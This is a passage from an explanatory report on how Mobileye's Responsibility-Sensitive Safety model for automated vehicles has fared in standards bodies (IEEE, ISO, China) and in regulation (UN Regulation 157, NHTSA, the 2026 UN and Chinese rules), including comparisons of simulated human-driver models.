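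IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), helps developers choose the values missing from IEEE 2846. It is a recommended practice, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. A developer first identifies the relevant IEEE 2846 scenarios and road users, then decides which assumptions apply and how they should change as the situation develops. Finally, the developer chooses values and validates them by analysing whether the safety model's resulting behaviour meets the developer's performance objectives. For car-following, a developer might take a braking limit from traffic data and then examine whether the resulting gaps are both safe enough and short enough for normal traffic. The practice gives companies a method for justifying their values, but they may still choose different ones.

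*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the method in IEEE 2846 to uniD, a dataset of recorded traffic, to calculate limits that developers could use as starting conditions for tests in simulation or on real roads. The paper shows that people outside the standard's working group could apply its method, though limits drawn from one dataset may not hold elsewhere.

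The amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios involving lane changes and more types of road user. Its planned scope also included merging lanes and guidelines for combining simple scenarios into complex ones. Like the original, it does not prescribe how an ADS should behave, according to the IEEE (2023) outline. The group had hoped to finish by early 2024, but in May 2026 IEEE was still selling an approved draft and planned to publish the formal amendment that summer.

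By then the group had eight active voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. IEEE (2026) does not list Intel or Mobileye among them, although the group also had four non-voting companies. Nvidia still had a vote in the group, which Intel had first led, and the group now worked mainly on a subject that did not depend on either company's model.

### China's T/ITS 0116-2019

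A Chinese standard appears to have adopted much more of RSS than IEEE 2846 did. The China ITS Industry Alliance, an intelligent transport association, approved T/ITS 0116-2019, *Technical Requirement of Safety Assurance of AV Decision Making*. Mobileye describes it as a "1.0 standard" that bases its principles of safe planning on RSS, including minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. If that description is accurate, the standard includes a definition of danger and a rule for how the vehicle must respond, the two parts of RSS that IEEE 2846 does not require. However, the description comes from the company that created RSS, and it does not include the values the standard uses or explain how closely the standard's formulas follow Mobileye's.

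The alliance also has lower standing than some accounts suggested. Its T/ITS documents are "group standards", a Chinese category for standards that associations issue. The label appears on the cover of a later T/ITS document, a 2023 standard on the skills that safety officers need in road tests of automated vehicles. Mobileye had called the alliance "the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market", and Tom's Hardware had attributed the plan to use RSS to China's transport ministry.

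Group standards are voluntary. For example, under the rules of a separate body, the China Intelligent Transportation Systems Association, members and others can choose whether to adopt its group standards, which often address areas that national or industry standards do not yet cover and may not conflict with mandatory national standards (中国智能交通协会, 2022). A carmaker could therefore ignore T/ITS 0116-2019 without breaking the law, but not the binding standard that China adopted in 2026.

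In its account, Mobileye names no company that built a car to T/ITS 0116-2019 and no authority that tested one against it. Baidu is the most likely user of the standard, because it had already added RSS to Apollo and planned to test the model in Chinese traffic. But Baidu announced those plans before the standard existed, so they are not evidence that anyone applied it.

### From an industry white paper to ISO

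RSS reached ISO through *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper that eleven companies published on 2 July 2019. They were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. In a joint announcement on Infineon's website (2019), they called the paper a "non-binding" framework for developing, testing and validating automated passenger cars.

The paper begins with 12 principles, derives from each the capabilities that a safe vehicle needs, and then identifies the technical elements that provide them. RSS appears under one element, drive planning, which supports the ability to "create a collision-free and lawful driving plan", according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Auto Industry Leaders Publish New Automated Driving Safety Framework*. In that announcement, which the Alliance republished, Intel presented the paper as building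 on RSS and adding to its "global acceptance". RSS was one part of a framework that also covered the rest of the vehicle, so describing the paper as building on RSS exaggerates the model's role. Still, several of the companies were large carmakers with no obligation to include Mobileye's model.

Mobileye reported that ISO then adopted the white paper and published it as a technical report, ISO/TR 4804:2020. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the report as guidance on designing safety and cybersecurity into systems that drive themselves under limited conditions. By including RSS, the report brought the model to the attention of engineers across the industry, but it obliged no one to use it, because technical reports provide information and set no requirements.

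In April 2025 ISO withdrew the report and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists a fully revised scope and added requirements among the main changes. None of the specification's clauses or annexes is specifically about RSS. The headings for its "example solutions" include setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk and validating a system by computing collision rates. Both rely on the kind of statistical evidence that Mobileye had hoped a formal model would make less important. RSS could still be among the examples in the long annexes, but the specification does not require it.

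ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera being unable to recognise an unusual object, has a weaker connection with RSS. Mobileye lists it on its RSS page beside IEEE 2846 and the Chinese standard, but describes it only as guidance on design, verification and validation, whereas it claims that RSS is the basis of the Chinese standard. The documented link between RSS and ISO 21448 is through IEEE 2846. The group behind IEEE 2846 sought a liaison with the developers of ISO 21448 to keep the two standards consistent, and the catalogue entry for IEEE's *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) records that IEEE 2846 refers to a 2021 draft of ISO 21448. A company can use RSS to address some of the hazards ISO 21448 covers, such as driving too close to other vehicles, but will need other methods for the perception failures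 that RSS assumes do not occur.

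## Have regulators written RSS into their rules?

The United Nations has not made RSS compulsory, but UN Regulation 157, which compares automated vehicles with a simulated human driver, offers a very similar formula as guidance. In 2020, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, described RSS as one of several ideas for a future safety framework but did not propose it as a standard. The UN's newest rules, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to make a reasoned case that their systems are safe. China's binding standard, issued two months later, builds on those rules.

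### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the version in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and must prevent any collision that "can be safely avoided without causing another one". The second requirement is binding and almost identical to the fifth RSS rule. The similarity does not prove that the UN took the wording from Mobileye, because the idea is also common sense.

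RSS had less influence on the regulation's numerical rules. One of these sets a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) expresses it as a time gap that rises to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. With the values used earlier to illustrate RSS, the RSS safe gap at that speed would be about 33 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 19 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². The UN's rule is easier to check because it requires no assumptions about braking, but it does not account for the speed of the car ahead.

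Another rule covers cut-ins, where a car moves into the lane just ahead. It uses the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or direction. Once the other car is 30 cm inside the lane, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{u_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

where $u_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the limit is about 1.3 seconds, or 14 metres. This assumes that the other car keeps its speed, whereas RSS allows for it to brake hard.

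### The two simulated drivers

These rules give no general definition of a preventable crash. An annex to the regulation therefore provides two "performance models" as guidance, which simulate a competent and careful human driver. In both, the driver can brake but not steer. The models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and "cut-outs", where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, it counts as preventable and a real system should avoid it too.

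Japan proposed the first model. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices it once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² in a further 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, which at a closing speed of 40 km/h means a gap of less than about 22 metres.

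The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model, developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Its driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to the risk. In a cut-in, the driver first predicts whether the other car will reach their path before they have passed it. If so, they compare the gap ahead with two distances. The longer one is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=u_e\tau+\frac{u_e^2}{2b_{\text{comf}}}-\frac{u_o^2}{2b_{\max}}+d_1$$

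where

- $u_e$ and $u_o$ are the speeds of the automated vehicle and the other vehicle;
- $\tau$ is the reaction time, 0.75 seconds;
- $b_{\text{comf}}$ is comfortable braking, 4 m/s²;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking by the other vehicle, 7 m/s²;
- $d_1$ is a margin of 2 metres.

This is the RSS formula without acceleration during the response time, plus the margin. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, it gives 72.7 metres, compared with 70.7 metres without the margin. The shorter distance, $d_{\text{unsafe}}$, leaves out the margin and assumes that the automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². In this example, it is 33.2 metres.

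Unlike RSS, the model brakes harder as the gap shrinks between the two distances. After allowing for the margin again, the driver does nothing if the gap is more than about 75 metres, brakes at 2 m/s² at 55 metres, and brakes at 4 m/s² at 35 metres. A separate calculation can raise braking to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

The similar formula does not prove copying. Alms and colleagues point out that RSS itself resembles Gipps' model, an older description of how drivers follow one another. But unlike in Nvidia's case, there is direct evidence that the JRC studied RSS before the UN adopted the JRC's model.

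### Why the JRC looked at RSS

*Safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, November 2020) set out the JRC's concerns about Japan's model: nobody had properly validated its results, it would be hard to extend to other situations, and it made no allowance for technology that could outperform a human. The JRC considered using a "safety envelope" instead, a space around the vehicle that other road users must not enter. Its main example of this approach was RSS.

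Ciuffo and colleagues saw advantages in a transparent rule based on physics, with values that regulators could tighten as technology improved. But they warned that requiring vehicles to stay within the envelope would restrict how manufacturers designed them to drive, and that fixed values might hinder innovation. They proposed using the envelope only to decide which crashes were preventable. Vehicles would not have to follow the model itself, so its role would be much smaller than Mobileye had wanted for RSS.

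The JRC then simulated cut-ins using RSS, Japan's model and the regulation's time-to-collision rule. The automated vehicle travelled at 60 km/h, and the closing speed was 10, 30 or 50 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues concluded that RSS was "significantly more ambitious" than the other two, because it classed more crashes as preventable.

RSS did worse than Japan's simulated driver in some slow cut-ins. The simulated driver did not brake, so the automated vehicle passed before the other car entered its lane. Under RSS, the automated vehicle braked and the two cars collided. The JRC therefore suggested treating a crash as unavoidable only if both RSS and the simulated driver failed to prevent it.

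### How RSS compared with the adopted models

The JRC later compared RSS with its own Fuzzy Safety Model and the regulation's two existing models. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) simulated the three motorway situations and tested the models' classifications against real traffic data. They found that anticipation greatly reduced unavoidable crashes, and judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the most suitable of the four. They had designed that model themselves, so their judgement needs independent testing.

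*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes one such test, from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of braking by the car ahead from drone recordings of German motorways. The original drivers had not come close to crashing, so the researchers made the situations harder, running each one ten times with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds.

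| Model | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 8,190 cut-outs | Crashes in 4,820 cases of braking ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time-to-collision rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Japan's model | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

RSS had the fewest crashes in every situation. The difference was largest when the car ahead braked, where Japan's model crashed in 27% of runs and RSS in about 0.1%. De Gelder and Op den Camp explain that Japan's model and the time-to-collision rule brake too late because they do not account for the other car's deceleration. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model both compare stopping distances.

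Alms and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Centre, adapted the JRC's published code and simulated cut-ins. At lower speeds, 5.3% of runs ended in a crash with RSS, 5.6% with the Fuzzy Safety Model and 25.5% with Japan's model. At higher speeds, the figures were 10.4%, 11.5% and 26.9%.

These results show that the JRC cannot justify preferring its own model on crash avoidance alone, but they do not make RSS the best benchmark. The TNO study was designed to examine how to describe test scenarios, not to rank the models. A benchmark also has to represent what a careful person could do. If the benchmark were a model that avoided every crash, every crash would count as "preventable", including those that no human could have avoided.

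### Is RSS all or nothing?

The JRC's main objection was that RSS, like the regulation's existing models, assumes that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. Mattas and colleagues argue that a defensive driver would slow down gently before an emergency developed.

RSS has a sharp threshold. With the values in the example above, a car 71 metres behind another may continue, but at 70 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder after its response time. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, the car would barely brake at either distance.

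However, the model as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined it requires a minimum rate of braking, not full braking. It also lets the car's planning software slow down earlier. How hard the car brakes therefore depends partly on the values chosen for the model. In its 2020 simulations, the JRC assumed the car would brake at 6 m/s² when calculating the safe distance, but then had it brake at about 7.6 m/s². A lower assumed rate would have produced a longer safe distance and allowed earlier, gentler braking.

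The objection is therefore stronger when RSS is used as a simulated human driver than when it is used as a limit on an automated driving system. Regulation 157 needed a simulated human driver, and RSS does not describe how people drive before a situation becomes dangerous.

### Do the adopted models behave like careful drivers?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both adopted models on 38 real near-crashes and found that neither matched human drivers well. The events came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads. In each event, another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked to avoid it. They reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

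Japan's model braked in 34 events, and braked later than the human driver in 27 of them. Its median delay compared with the human was 0.5 seconds. It crashed three times, each time when the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model reacts to the other car's position in its lane and takes the same time to respond however urgent the situation is.

The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but often braked very early. It responded before the human in 28 of the 38 events, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In five events it responded more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

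If the simulated driver reacts too slowly, an unsafe system can pass, but if it brakes at every small sideways movement, the regulator may demand more than a careful human could achieve.

The sample was small and covered only cut-ins. The human drivers had no collisions because the researchers chose only near-crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the group was no more careful than average. If so, a good model of a careful driver should brake somewhat earlier than these drivers did, which makes the delays in Japan's model more worrying.

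The test did not include RSS, and the criticism of the Fuzzy Safety Model concerns the prediction of sideways movement, not the stopping-distance formula that resembles RSS.

The JRC has continued to develop these benchmarks. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added evasive lane changes to one of the regulation's models and found that this set a more demanding standard, especially when the two vehicles' speeds differed greatly. The fifth RSS rule likewise calls for an evasive manoeuvre where one is safe.

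### RSS in the United States

In late 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a possible safety framework for ADSs (NHTSA, 2020). It divided the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control, and asked which aspects it should regulate and how it should measure them.

NHTSA described RSS without endorsing it. It listed the model among outside proposals, alongside Nvidia's Safety Force Field, the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* and a 2018 report by RAND, a research organisation. The RAND report proposed a partial framework for defining, measuring and communicating safety that did not favour any company or technology.

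The agency was also developing its own measure, MPrISM, which calculates whether a crash could occur within a short time if the automated vehicle made the best possible choices and everyone else made the worst. RSS is less pessimistic because it assumes that other road users will behave in reasonably foreseeable ways.

NHTSA considered it too early for a binding performance standard, warning that a premature one might measure the wrong thing, give a false sense of security or hold back new technology. This position directly challenged Mobileye's campaign for an agreed definition of safe driving.

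Regulators could still use RSS-based measures such as those from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility. An outside observer could calculate them without access to the vehicle's software, if the observer could track the surrounding traffic accurately.

More than five years after NHTSA's notice, American carmakers were still asking for agreed measures. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told the agency in February 2026 that nobody could yet quantify a comparison with a human driver, and asked it to work with industry and researchers on objective measures and pass criteria for particular scenarios. RSS distances could contribute to such measures, but the association's argument also applies to Regulation 157, whose two models of a human driver brake at different times.

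### The UN's 2026 rules

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules apply to much more than lane keeping on motorways, so three simulated situations could not cover everything a vehicle might meet.

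The benchmark for automated driving systems is still a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) similarly reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human.

The main change is that a manufacturer must demonstrate this with a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single numerical threshold. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, states that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

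A manufacturer could use RSS in its safety case. For example, it could present the proof that its planning software keeps a safe distance, justify the assumed braking rates with traffic data, and add separate evidence that its sensors detect other vehicles reliably. It could also support its case with another model. An assessor would have to judge whether the whole argument was convincing, and the outcome would be much less predictable than that of checking a formula.

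Guidance on the rules may eventually make those decisions more consistent. The UN's working group was still drafting it in mid-2026 and planned to discuss a revised version that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft covers the evidence manufacturers should provide, so it could give formal models such as RSS a clearer role without making them compulsory.

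### China's binding standard

China helped write the global rules while preparing its own mandatory standard. The standard, issued in August 2026 and in force from July 2027, covers level 3 and level 4 systems. A level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, whereas a level 4 system does not depend on a person to do so.

The Chinese standard sets more detailed technical requirements than the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026, while the standard was awaiting approval, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the standard set minimum safety requirements for each level of automation and introduced standardised test scenarios. The standard also strengthened user training to discourage people from misusing the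 systems or trusting them too much.

Since the standard builds on the global rules, its benchmark is probably also a competent and careful driver. It emphasizes test scenarios, whereas Mobileye's original approach was meant to avoid relying on a fixed list of them. These accounts do not show whether any of the standard's requirements use RSS-like formulas, as Mobileye says the voluntary T/ITS 0116-2019 does.
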